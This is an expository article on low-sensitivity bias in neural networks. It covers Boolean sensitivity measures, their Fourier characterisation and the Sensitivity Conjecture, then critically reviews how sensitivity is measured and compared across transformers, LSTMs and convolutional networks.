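# Low-sensitivity bias in neural networks: do trained models prefer smooth functions of their inputs?

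## What does it mean for a function to have low sensitivity?

Low-sensitivity bias is the tendency of neural networks to compute functions whose output seldom changes when a small part of the input changes. It is relevant to two open questions in machine learning. The first is why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data. The second is why some networks, especially transformers, fail at tasks as simple as telling whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Complexity theorists began using sensitivity in the 1980s to study functions of bits, and most of the exact results about it still concern such functions.

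### Networks, training and inductive bias

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines its incoming numbers using the parameters and applies a simple nonlinear operation, and the last layer produces the output. Before training, the parameters are set to random values (random initialisation). Training needs a set of examples with known answers, called the training set, and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing its derivative with respect to every parameter and moving each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A network generalises if it also does well on inputs outside the training set.

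The training examples alone do not determine a function's outputs on other inputs. For example, a function that maps ten bits to yes or no has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2^1024 such functions. A training set of 100 different inputs leaves the other 924 answers open, so 2^924 functions fit the data perfectly, and most of them are useless. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of these functions rather than another. It can come from the network's design, the random starting point or the training procedure.

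Two designs come up often in this literature, the LSTM and the transformer. Both take a sequence of tokens (words or bits) as input. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which processes the tokens one at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes all positions at once. It keeps a vector of numbers for each position. In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each vector a weighted average of information from the others, with weights that the network computes from the vectors. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately, and layer normalisation rescales the result. To classify a whole string, the transformer computes its answer from the last layer's vector at a single position.

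### Counting the flips that matter

Let f be a function that maps a string x of n bits to one bit, and write x⊕i for the string x with its i-th bit flipped. The sensitivity of f at x is

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x⊕i).

It is a whole number between 0 and n. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2^n inputs,

as(f) = (1/2^n) · Σₓ s(f, x),

and the maximum sensitivity is the largest value of s(f, x) at any input. Dividing the average by n gives the normalised average sensitivity, which is the probability that a random flip of a random input changes the output. The sensitivity profile keeps everything that an average throws away. It is the list K₀, K₁, …, Kₙ, where Kⱼ counts the inputs at which f has sensitivity exactly j.

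Terminology varies. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook, calls average sensitivity "total influence" because it is the sum of every bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping that bit changes the output. Complexity theorists usually use "sensitivity" alone to mean the maximum. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, use it to mean the normalised average. This choice is practical because sampling gives a good estimate of an average. For inputs longer than ten bits, they used 10,000 random strings. Sampling is a poor way to estimate the maximum, which a handful of rare inputs may determine.

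Networks output real numbers, so some authors replace the count with a sum of squared changes. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use ¼ · Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x⊕i)|², which equals the ordinary count when the outputs are +1 and −1. By this measure, the mean of n bits with values +1 and −1 has an average sensitivity of only 1/n. Others have extended sensitivity to inputs that are not bits, including Vasudeva and colleagues, whose version is cited in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025).

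### Three functions on three bits

The eight three-bit strings can be placed at the corners of a cube so that each edge joins two strings that differ in one bit. A function's sensitivity at a corner is the number of edges meeting there along which its value changes.

The function that returns the first bit changes only when the first bit flips, so every input has sensitivity 1 and the average sensitivity is also 1.

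The three-bit majority function returns whichever bit occurs more often. No single flip changes the result at 000 or 111, so both inputs have sensitivity 0. At 001 the majority is 0. Flipping the first bit gives 101 and flipping the second gives 011, which both have majority 1, while flipping the third gives 000, which still has majority 0. The sensitivity at 001 is therefore 2, and by symmetry it is 2 at all six inputs that contain both 0s and 1s. The average sensitivity over all eight inputs is (2·0 + 6·2)/8 = 1.5.

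Parity reports whether the number of ones is even or odd. Any flip changes that number by one, so every input has sensitivity 3.

| Function on 3 bits | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | Average | Normalised | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Majority | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The three functions differ more in average sensitivity as inputs get longer. The first bit still has average sensitivity 1, the minimum for a function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. O'Donnell (2012) shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that only the single-bit functions and their negations reach this minimum. Parity on n bits has average sensitivity n. A k-sparse function, which depends on at most k of its bits, has average sensitivity at most k at any input length, because flipping the other bits doesn't change its output.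 Parity over k chosen bits has average sensitivity exactly k.

Majority lies in between. Flipping a bit changes the result only when the other n − 1 bits split evenly, which for odd n happens with probability close to √(2/(πn)). Summing over n bits gives an average sensitivity of about √(2n/π), which is about 8 for 101 bits. But no input has sensitivity 8. About 16 per cent of the strings have sensitivity 51 and the rest have sensitivity 0, a split that is visible in the profile but not in the average.

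The figure of 51 is about n/2, but Hahn and Rofin give majority's sensitivity on nearly balanced inputs as n, which is too high by about a factor of two. With 51 ones and 50 zeros, turning any one into a zero changes the output, but turning a zero into a one does not. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) correctly states the maximum as n/2, rounded down, plus one. The error does not affect the growth rates that Hahn and Rofin derive from their value.

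### How low is low?

A function's sensitivity can be judged against that of a random function, whose 2^n outputs are each set by a fair coin toss. The random function's outputs at x and x⊕i are independent, so they differ with probability 1/2, and the expected sensitivity at every input is n/2. The expected average sensitivity is therefore also n/2. In *Analysis of random Boolean networks using the average sensitivity*, Schober and Bossert (2007) credit this theorem to Bernasconi.

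An expected value would mean little if individual functions scattered widely around it. They hardly scatter at all. The normalised average sensitivity is the fraction of the n·2^(n−1) edges of the n-dimensional cube along which the function changes. For a random function, what happens on one edge is independent of what happens on any other single edge, even one that shares a corner with it. The variance of the average sensitivity therefore works out at n/2^(n+1). On 20 bits the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.003. Majority on 20 bits, with an average sensitivity of about 3.5, lies some two thousand standard deviations below the mean. (On three bits it sits exactly at n/2, which is a good reason not to judge these things by small cases.)

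Low-sensitivity functions are no more common than high-sensitivity ones, so their number would not explain why a network favors them. Given any f, define g to agree with f on strings with an even number of ones and to disagree with it on all others. Flipping a bit changes g exactly when it leaves f unchanged, so s(g, x) = n − s(f, x) at every input. This pairs up the functions, so exactly as many have average sensitivity 2 as have average sensitivity n − 2. Kövér and colleagues also consider whether low-sensitivity functions are simply more common, but they use the profile to answer the question. Each input of a random function has sensitivity 0 with probability 1/2^n, so the expected number of such inputs among all 2^n is one, and the probability that there are none is about 0.37.

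A learner that picked evenly among all the functions consistent with a modest training set would thus almost always choose one with average sensitivity very near n/2. If trained networks have much lower sensitivity even when the data allow otherwise, that needs explaining. The first explanation to check is an imbalance in the outputs. If a function's outputs are random but a share p of them are ones, its expected average sensitivity is 2np(1 − p), as Schober and Bossert report. At p = 0.1, that is 0.18n. Low sensitivity is therefore less interesting in a network that gives nearly every input the same answer.

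### Sensitivity as a weighted sum of parities

There is a second way to compute average sensitivity, and much of the theory depends on it. Recode the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, in the inputs and in the output. The parity of a subset S of the bits is then simply their product, χ_S(x), and every function of n bits has a unique expression as a weighted sum of such products:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · χ_S(x).

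The Fourier expansion of f is f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S)·χ_S(x), where S ranges over all subsets of the input bits and χ_S(x) is the parity of the bits in S. The weight f̂(S) is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs, so it measures how closely f agrees with that parity. If f has outputs ±1, the squared weights add up to 1. The degree of f is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero weight.

Now flip bit i. Every product that contains xᵢ changes sign and every other product stays as it was, so half the difference between f(x) and f(x⊕i) equals the sum of f̂(S)·χ_S(x) over the subsets that contain i. That half-difference is ±1 when the flip changes the output and 0 when it does not. Its average square is therefore the influence of bit i, and it also equals the sum of the squared weights of the subsets containing i. Add this up over all n bits, and each subset gets counted once for every bit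 in it:

as(f) = Σ_S |S| · f̂(S)².

We can check this with the majority function on three bits, which expands to ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. All four squared coefficients are ¼. The three single-bit terms contribute 3 · 1 · ¼ = 0.75 and the three-bit term contributes 3 · ¼ = 0.75, so the total is 1.5, the same as before.

The squared weights add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and average sensitivity is the average size of a subset drawn with those probabilities. A function with low average sensitivity has most of its weight on parities of few bits. These parities are analogous to low-frequency waves in the Fourier analysis of sound, which connects low sensitivity to spectral bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit the low-frequency parts of a target first.

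### The discrete counterpart of smoothness

A continuous function is smooth, in one standard sense, if nearby inputs always have nearby outputs; its Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the output can change. A function with only two possible outputs cannot change by a small amount, but it can change rarely. On that ground, Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015), in *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, treat maximum sensitivity as the analogue of the Lipschitz constant. They prove that if f has maximum sensitivity s, and noise flips each bit of an input independently with probability δ, the output changes with probability below 2δs. This holds at every input and for strings of any length. With s = 3 and a flip rate of one per cent, a string of 1,000 bits has about ten flips, yet the output stays the same at least 94 per cent of the time. The parity of the same string would stay the same only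 about half the time.

A smooth curve also lets us estimate a missing value from the values around it. Similarly, if f has sensitivity at most s, we can work out f(x) from the values at any 2s + 1 neighbours of x, meaning strings one flip away. The value f(x) must match the majority of theirs, because otherwise at least s + 1 neighbours would disagree with x and its sensitivity would exceed s. If we know f on all strings with at most 2s ones, we can apply this rule to strings with 2s + 1 ones, then 2s + 2, and so on. Those starting values therefore determine f completely, so few such functions exist. On 20 bits, with s = 2, there are at most 2^6196 of them, out of 2^1048576 functions in total.

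Smooth continuous functions have good approximations by polynomials of low degree. Around 1990, Nisan and Szegedy asked what amounts to the discrete version of this, whether a function of low maximum sensitivity must also have low degree in its Fourier expansion. Their Sensitivity Conjecture stayed open for almost thirty years, until Huang (2019) proved in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* that the degree is at most the square of the maximum sensitivity. The bound is exact for some functions. For example, a function that splits nine bits into three groups of three and outputs 1 if every group contains a one has maximum sensitivity 3 and degree 9.

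The proof starts with a function f of degree n. (If the degree is smaller, we can pick one of the largest subsets with nonzero weight, fix the bits outside it and work with the rest.) Form the partner function g from the pairing argument above, which in the ±1 coding is f multiplied by the parity of all n bits. The average of g is the weight that f gives to the full set of bits. This is nonzero because f has degree n, so g takes one of its two values on more than half of the cube's corners. Huang showed that any collection of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least √n neighbours in the collection. He proved this by placing signs on the cube's edges so that the resulting matrix has only the eigenvalues √n and −√n. Neighbours with equal values of g have different values of f, so f has sensitivity at least √n at that corner. Gotsman and Linial had linked the two problems in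 1992, but the statement about corners remained unproved until Huang's work.

These results concern maximum sensitivity, and a low average sensitivity guarantees less. The function that outputs 1 only when all n bits are 1 has average sensitivity n/2^(n−1), which is about 0.00004 for 20 bits, yet its degree and its sensitivity at the all-ones string are both n. Treating the squared weights as probabilities shows that the total squared weight on subsets of k or more bits is at most as(f)/k, where as(f) is the average sensitivity. For majority on 101 bits, subsets of 80 or more bits therefore carry at most about a tenth of the squared weight. An experiment that finds low average sensitivity in a network thus shows that the network's function is close to one of low degree, but doesn't show how the network behaves at its worst inputs.

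## How is sensitivity measured in networks that read images and text?

To measure the sensitivity of a network that reads images or text, researchers have to choose which inputs to use, how to change them and what to record about the output. These choices can change which of two functions appears more sensitive. A bit can be changed in only one way, but a word can be replaced with tens of thousands of others, and a patch of an image can vary continuously. Averaging over every possible input also makes little sense, because nearly all strings of words are gibberish and nearly all grids of pixels look like static.

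### Sampled flips

The only difficulty with bit strings is that there can be too many to test them all. A researcher can instead draw a string at random, run the network on it and on each of its n neighbours, and record the share of neighbours whose answer differs. The average share over many strings estimates the normalised average sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues did this for strings of up to 200 bits. The share for one string lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1/2, and a sample of 10,000 strings gives a standard error of at most 0.005, whatever their length. At 200 bits, a sample of that size takes about two million runs of the network. Flipping just one random bit per string would take 20,000 runs, with the same error bound.

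### Noise in one token at a time

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, carried the idea over to images and text by treating both as sequences of tokens. In an image, a token is a small square patch of pixels. In text, it is the embedding of a word or word fragment, meaning the list of numbers that the network has learned to represent it. Their measure is

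S(Φ) = (1/T) · E[ Σ_τ 1{ sign Φ(X) ≠ sign Φ(X^τ) } ],

where Φ is the network, X is an input with T tokens from the dataset, and X^τ is the same input after the numbers in token τ have received independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The term in braces counts 1 if the noise changes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. With more than two classes, the comparison is between predicted classes.

Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, by cutting each photograph into 64 patches. They added noise to one patch, checked whether the network's prediction changed, then restored the patch and moved on to the next. A sensitivity of 0.005 means that one noisy patch in 200 changes the prediction.

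Replacing the token with a random one would be the closest analogue of flipping a bit. They decided against this because a random token may be nothing like the original, whereas sensitivity on bits is defined by an input's nearest neighbours. With noise, the experimenter can set the size of the neighbourhood through σ².

### The Jacobian norm

If the changes are small enough, derivatives can replace sampling. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used the input-output Jacobian of image classifiers. This is the matrix J(x) whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of the i-th output with respect to the j-th number in the input. Its Frobenius norm reduces the matrix to one number,

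‖J(x)‖ = √( Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² ),

and they averaged this number over test images.

The Jacobian norm measures how far the outputs move when tiny noise is added to the whole input at once. If the noise in each input number is independent and Gaussian with small variance ε, the outputs move by approximately J(x) times the noise. The average squared movement is then approximately ε · ‖J(x)‖², because the products of noise in different input numbers average to zero. The norm requires no choice of noise size, but it is a limited guide to larger changes. Novak and colleagues mostly studied networks that are linear within small regions of the input space, where the Jacobian is constant inside a region and can be quite different in the next. They therefore also counted how often the region changes as an image slides sideways.

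### Block sensitivity for text

A noisy embedding usually corresponds to no word at all. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, stayed with real words and weighted each substitution by how plausible it is in context. Let f give a sentence a score between −1 and 1, and let P be a set of positions in the sentence x. The subset sensitivity is

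s(f, x, P) = Var( f(X) | X agrees with x outside P ),

where X follows the distribution of natural text. The block sensitivity bs(f, x) comes from cutting the sentence into non-overlapping blocks, adding up their subset sensitivities, and taking the cut that gives the largest total. If the inputs are random bits and every block is a single position, the total is the ordinary sensitivity. Each variance is then 1 if the flip changes an output of ±1, and 0 otherwise.

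Two film reviews show why the plausibility of substitute words matters. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the surrounding praise makes another positive adjective likely in place of "gorgeous". All ten sampled substitutes left the review positive, so the subset sensitivity of that word was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", both "bleak" and "honest" could plausibly replace "funny", and the subset sensitivity was 0.58. Blocks of several words also matter, because replacing a whole phrase can change a review's sentiment even when replacing any single word in it can't. For example, replacing all three adjectives in the first review could make it negative. The block sensitivity was 0.93 for the first review and 1.88 for the second.

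To estimate these numbers, Hahn and colleagues drew ten substitutes for each set of positions from XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a sentence, and scored the results with RoBERTa, a transformer they had fine-tuned on the task. A sentence of n tokens has 2^n sets of positions, so they tried at most 8n + 256 of them, mainly runs of up to eight adjacent tokens. Trying fewer sets can only lower the estimate. On 20 short reviews where they could also try every set, the limit lowered the average from 1.59 to 1.35, but the two sets of estimates ranked the reviews almost identically (a correlation of 0.95).

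The aim is to measure how sensitive the task itself is, and the scoring network is only a stand-in, so it must be good at the task. When Hahn and colleagues used an LSTM that did no better than chance at judging whether one passage implies another, they got a sensitivity estimate of about 0.5 for every input. They also asked people to label the sampled sentences. Block sensitivity computed from the human labels correlated with the RoBERTa version at 0.85 on film reviews and 0.91 on the implication task, though people rejected 11 to 18 per cent of the samples as making no sense.

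### Noise stability

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, proposed replacing average sensitivity altogether. Their measure applies noise to all input positions at once. Take a vector X of independent standard Gaussian numbers and a noisy copy Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z, where Z is fresh noise of the same kind and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of X survives. The noise stability of f is

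Stab_ρ(f) = E[ f(X) · f(Y) ].

When the inputs are bits, the corresponding noise flips each bit independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2. If a function outputs ±1, its noise stability is 1 minus twice the probability that the noise changes its output. It also equals Stab_ρ(f) = Σ_S ρ^|S| · f̂(S)², where f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient for the parity of the bits in S, so noise shrinks the contribution from parities of many bits much more than from parities of few bits. The Gaussian version has the same form, with Hermite polynomials in place of parities.

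This leads to a guarantee about degree. Suppose the squared weights add up to 1 and the stability is at least 1 − δ. Terms of degree below T contribute at most their squared weight to the stability, and terms of degree T or more contribute at most ρ^T times theirs. The total squared weight at degree T or more can therefore be no larger than δ/(1 − ρ^T). For instance, a stability of 0.98 at ρ = 0.9 leaves at most 2.5 per cent of the weight at degree 15 or above. (The lemma in the paper's main text has the sign of a logarithm the wrong way round, which would make T negative, but the appendix has it right.)

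One of Haris and colleagues' two objections to average sensitivity is that it is defined for functions of bits and has no natural extension to real-valued inputs. This seems overstated. For Gaussian inputs, the average squared Jacobian norm can be computed from the function's Hermite expansion by multiplying each term's degree by its squared coefficient and adding up the results. Average sensitivity on bits is the same sum computed from the Fourier expansion.

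The other objection is that average sensitivity doesn't explain why language models depend so heavily on a few tokens. Friedgut proved that a function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on few variables, but "few" can be exponential in the average sensitivity. For sequences of 256 tokens, Haris and colleagues interpret this theorem as allowing up to 1,024 tokens that each have at least a tenth of the total influence. They found only 5 to 10 such tokens in the language models GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa. But no function can have more than ten, because the influences add up to the total. Influence in these models is concentrated, since five such tokens hold at least half of it, but the comparison with 1,024 shows only that Friedgut's bound is loose.

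A better argument for noise stability is that it gives tighter bounds on the weight at high degrees. For degrees of 15 and above, Haris and colleagues calculated a bound of 0.19 for RoBERTa from average sensitivity and 0.02 from noise stability. For BERT, an older transformer, the bound fell only from 0.04 to 0.02. The two measures are also closely related. As ρ approaches 1, the noise-stability bound, δ/(1 − ρ^T), approaches the average sensitivity divided by T, which is the older bound. Average sensitivity thus describes the limit of very weak noise, while noise stability also covers stronger noise.

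### A pair that changes places

For 101-bit inputs, the parity of five chosen bits has a lower average sensitivity (5) than the majority of all 101 bits (about 8).

If each bit flips independently with probability 0.1 (ρ = 0.8), parity changes when an odd number of its five bits flip, which has probability (1 − 0.8⁵)/2, or about 34 per cent. Majority changes only about 20 per cent of the time because, although around ten bits flip, many of the flips cancel out and the winning margin is often larger than the net change.

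| | Parity of 5 bits | Majority of 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 5 | 8.0 |
| Output changes, each bit flipped with probability 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Output changes, each bit flipped with probability 0.1 | 34% | 20% |

At the lower noise level, usually at most one bit flips, and the functions rank in the same order as they do by average sensitivity. Which function counts as simpler depends on the noise level. A function can also have high noise stability even if it depends on many variables, as majority does, since it depends equally on all 101 bits.

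### Low sensitivity or few tokens?

Low sensitivity and dependence on few inputs often occur together, so a network that appears to prefer the first might actually prefer the second. Vasudeva and colleagues built an artificial dataset to separate the two. Each sequence has one of two labels. Each label has one special token of its own, which appears in every sequence with that label, and a larger set of common tokens. Every sequence contains common tokens from both sets, with more from the set that matches its label. A network can therefore find the right label either by detecting the special token or by comparing how many common tokens come from each set.

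This test measured sensitivity by replacing each token with a random one from the vocabulary instead of adding noise. In one setting, the special token appeared three times and the vote among the common tokens was three to two. Changing a single token could overturn the vote but could not remove all three copies of the special token, so the sensitivity was 0 for the special-token rule and 0.2878 for the vote. In another setting, the special token appeared once and the vote was twelve to five, which gave 0.0339 for the special-token rule and 0 for the vote.

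They trained a network with a single attention layer on each version. To see which rule it had learned, they swapped in the wrong label's special token at test time. Accuracy fell to zero in the first version and stayed high in the second. The network had learned the less sensitive rule both times, even though the special token would have let it rely on very few tokens.

This rules out a simple preference for few tokens, but the less sensitive rule also had the stronger average signal in both settings. In the first setting, the difference in how often each token appears under each label is 12 times as large for the special tokens as for the common ones. In the second, it is about 1.6 times as large for the common tokens as for the special ones. Gradient descent tends to pick up strong average differences first, so a network with no preference about sensitivity itself could make the same choices.

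### Choices that can change the result

The size of the noise matters most when the measure counts changed predictions. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes and an input lies 3 units from it. Noise of variance 1 moves the input across the boundary with probability 0.001, while noise of variance 15 does so with probability 0.22. Vasudeva and colleagues used a variance of 1 on CIFAR-10, 5 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 15 on both text and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), so sensitivity values from different datasets are not comparable.

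Noise with a variance of 15 is very large for text. A network could multiply all its embeddings by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, and it would compute the same function of the words while being far less affected by a given amount of noise. To prevent this, Vasudeva and colleagues first applied layer normalisation, which gives the numbers in each embedding a variance of about 1. Noise of variance 15 is then almost four times as long as the embedding itself. Two unrelated embeddings of this scale are only about 1.4 embedding lengths apart, so the noisy token typically lands further from the original than a random word would. This weakens the argument for adding noise rather than replacing the token. However, the order of the architectures stayed the same when they reduced the variance to 4 on one text dataset, and when they tried several variances on CIFAR-10.

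A network can keep its prediction under noise because its scores barely move or because they started far from the decision boundary, the point where the prediction changes. Counting changed predictions doesn't distinguish between these cases. Vasudeva and colleagues compared networks with similar training accuracy, but such networks can still differ in their distance from the boundary.

Rescaling a classifier's scores can change its measured sensitivity without changing any prediction. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If two classes have scores that differ by 5, the favoured class has a probability of 0.993. Doubling all the scores doubles the Jacobian of the raw scores but shrinks the Jacobian of the probabilities by a factor of about 70, because the probabilities move even closer to 0 and 1. Novak and colleagues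 used probabilities because the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well.

Sensitivity also depends on the inputs at which it is measured. Novak and colleagues followed the output of a network along closed curves through the input space, after the network had learned to classify all its training images of handwritten digits correctly. It was much less sensitive near training images than between them or at random points, so averaging over random inputs, as is standard when inputs are strings of bits, would have given a much higher figure. Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity at training inputs because they wanted to know which of the functions that fit the data a network learns. For text, they also measured it at held-out examples and found similar results.

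The measured gap in sensitivity between two networks can depend on whether noise is added to one token or to all of them. With noise in one patch at a time, a standard convolutional network was about 17 times as sensitive as a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. With weaker noise across the whole image, it was only about twice as sensitive. Vasudeva and colleagues cite the larger gap as a reason to prefer the token-wise measure, but that reasoning is circular if the measure is supposed to test how large the gap is. On text, it is unclear whether there is a gap at all. Vasudeva and colleagues found transformers less sensitive than LSTMs on two collections of sentence pairs, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues found no such difference on two collections of film reviews. The two groups used different measures and different data, so either could account for the disagreement.

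## How sensitive are the functions that trained networks compute?

A trained network's sensitivity shows an inductive bias only if functions with other sensitivities could also have fit the training data. A network that has learned parity, for example, is highly sensitive because parity itself is. Researchers have therefore trained networks on data that very different functions could fit, or trained several architectures on the same data and compared the results.

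### Random labels on random strings

In the first systematic comparison, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size on 1,000 random 40-bit strings, each with a random label, until the networks made no errors on the training set. They used 20 such datasets, with 100 runs for each architecture, and estimated the normalised average sensitivity after every epoch (one pass through the training set).

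The training data in this design put almost no limit on the sensitivity of a function that fits them. Checking whether flipping a bit changes the label requires two strings that differ only in that bit, and the chance that 1,000 random 40-bit strings include such a pair is about 1 in 55,000. A typical training string differs from its nearest neighbour in about ten bits. A function that outputs 1 only on the 500 or so training strings with label 1 fits the data, and its normalised sensitivity is practically 0. Parity also fits if its output is corrected on the 500 or so training strings where it gives the wrong label, and the corrected function has a normalised sensitivity of practically 1. A function picked at random from all those that fit would have a normalised sensitivity very close to 1/2.

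Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both architectures, but the transformers ended up much less sensitive than the LSTMs. Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured 100 trained models on each of 15 datasets, and the transformers were again consistently less sensitive. Both architectures fitted their training data perfectly, so the difference must come from the architectures themselves or from how training acts on them.

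Kövér and colleagues later trained transformers, but no LSTMs, on 10,000 randomly labelled strings of the same length. They recorded the whole sensitivity profile and concluded that the bias towards low sensitivity persists after training. Their evidence for this is weaker because some of the networks never learned the labels. Those networks had sensitivities clustered around 0, but they aren't evidence of which functions a transformer prefers among those that fit the data.

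They also trained transformers on 100-bit strings labelled by simple rules. Sensitivities clustered at 1 when the label was the first bit, and at 0 and about half the string length when it was the majority bit. These are the correct values for the two functions, so the runs confirm that the networks learned their targets. However, a network with no bias about sensitivity would have given the same result if it had also learned them.

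### Sensitivity can rise or fall during training

Bhattamishra and colleagues interpret the rise in sensitivity as a sign that networks learn simpler patterns first. The starting point also matters, because with the usual random starting weights both architectures have low sensitivity before training, which leaves more room for it to rise than to fall.

Sparse functions, which depend on only a few bits, are a clearer test because the target's sensitivity is known. On 50-bit strings, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity again rose in both architectures. It stopped at the target's value in transformers but ended far above it in LSTMs that memorised the training set. Increasing either dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, or a penalty on large weights made LSTMs take longer to fit the data, but their sensitivity still ended above the target's.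 When either was increased further, the LSTMs could not fit the data at all.

Vasudeva and colleagues found that sensitivity can change before accuracy does. They trained a two-layer transformer on the parity of four bits out of 40, a function with a normalised sensitivity of 0.1. In all six settings, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for the first few epochs while sensitivity rose. Sensitivity settled at 0.1 as accuracy reached 100 per cent.

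Sensitivity fell in another of their experiments, in which they trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). This task is a standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does badly on new examples until, much later, its test accuracy suddenly jumps. They measured sensitivity by adding a little noise to the numbers' embeddings.

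Training accuracy reached its ceiling by about epoch 500, but test accuracy stayed low until it jumped at about epoch 9,800. Sensitivity dropped sharply in the first 500 epochs, rose until about epoch 3,000, and then fell smoothly for almost 7,000 epochs while test accuracy barely changed. After test accuracy jumped, sensitivity rose briefly and fell again. The overall size of the weights, another possible measure of progress that test accuracy doesn't show, stayed flat from epoch 3,000 to epoch 9,800.

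The long fall is good evidence that training can keep changing the function after the network has fitted every training example, and that here the change was towards lower sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues attribute the fall to the network gradually learning to represent numbers as waves, a solution that earlier work had found in networks trained on this task. But a fall in sensitivity doesn't reliably signal that a network is about to generalise, since sensitivity also fell in the first 500 epochs, when the network was memorising. Growing embeddings could also have produced part of the long fall, because noise of a fixed size is smaller relative to larger embeddings. The total size of the weights stayed flat, which makes this less likely, but the embeddings could still have grown while other weights shrank.

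These experiments are compatible. On sparse parity, the networks started out less sensitive than the target function and had to become more sensitive to match it. On modular addition, the memorised solution was more sensitive to noise than the general rule that replaced it.

### Transformers and other networks on images

No target function is known for photographs, so the evidence comes from differences between architectures. Vasudeva and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 to similar training accuracy. Two were vision transformers (ViT-small and ViT-simple), two were convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121), which slide small filters across the image, and one was a hybrid (ConvMixer).

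The table shows their results for images and text. The last column is the lowest value among the other networks divided by the highest value among the transformers, which is the smallest ratio between the two groups.

| Dataset | Noise variance | Transformers | Other networks | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1 | ViT-small 0.0050, ViT-simple 0.0014 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 | 17× |
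| SVHN (house numbers) | 1 | ViT-small 0.0147 | ResNet-18 0.0516 | 3.5× |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 | ViT-small 0.0098 | Convolutional 0.0453, fully connected 0.0505 and 0.0559 | 4.6× |
| ImageNet (photographs, pretrained networks) | 15 | ViT-L/16 0.0191 | ConvNeXt 0.0342 | 1.8× |
| MRPC (sentence pairs) | 15 | RoBERTa 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 | 75× |
| QQP (question pairs) | 15 | RoBERTa 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 | 3× |

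On average, noise changed DenseNet's prediction at about 24 of the 64 patches in a CIFAR-10 photograph, ResNet's and ConvMixer's at about 5, and the two transformers' at 0.3 and 0.1. The two transformers differ by a factor of about 4, as do the two standard convolutional networks, so the gap between the groups is much larger than the differences within them. The gap depends heavily on the data, though. With the same amount of noise, ResNet-18 and ViT-small differed by a factor of 17 on CIFAR-10 but only 3.5 on images of house numbers.

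Taking in an image as separate patches is not enough to produce the low sensitivity measured in vision transformers. The test adds noise to one patch at a time, which might make a model that works with patches look insensitive. But ConvMixer also starts by cutting the image into patches, which it combines using convolutions and no attention, and its sensitivity was almost identical to ResNet's.

Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that other parts of the transformer are responsible for its lower sensitivity. They can't tell which, because ConvMixer replaces both attention and the transformer's feedforward part with convolutions. A cleaner experiment would replace one component at a time. On Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks, which have neither convolutions nor attention, were slightly more sensitive than the convolutional network. This suggests that convolutions don't cause the other networks'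 sensitivity, and that something in the transformer lowers its sensitivity.

The sensitivity of ViT-small on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same with 4, 8 or 10 layers and with 16, 24 or 32 attention heads (attention operations that run side by side in a layer). Training with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, raised it only slightly compared with the simpler version used for the main comparison.

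The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a more serious concern. It was 0.1 for ViT-small and 0.2 for ViT-simple, but only 0.001 for ResNet-18 and 0.005 for DenseNet-121. Architectures often need different learning rates to train well, but the rate can also affect which solution gradient descent reaches. ConvMixer, again the most useful comparison, had a rate of 0.06, close to ViT-small's, but was still about 17 times as sensitive, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

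The ImageNet comparison shows that the difference can also appear in large pretrained networks, but it is weaker evidence about architecture. Both networks were 85 per cent accurate, but the transformer was the "Large" model of its family and the convolutional network was a "Tiny" one. The gap was less than twofold, and differences in size and pretraining could have created it or hidden a larger one.

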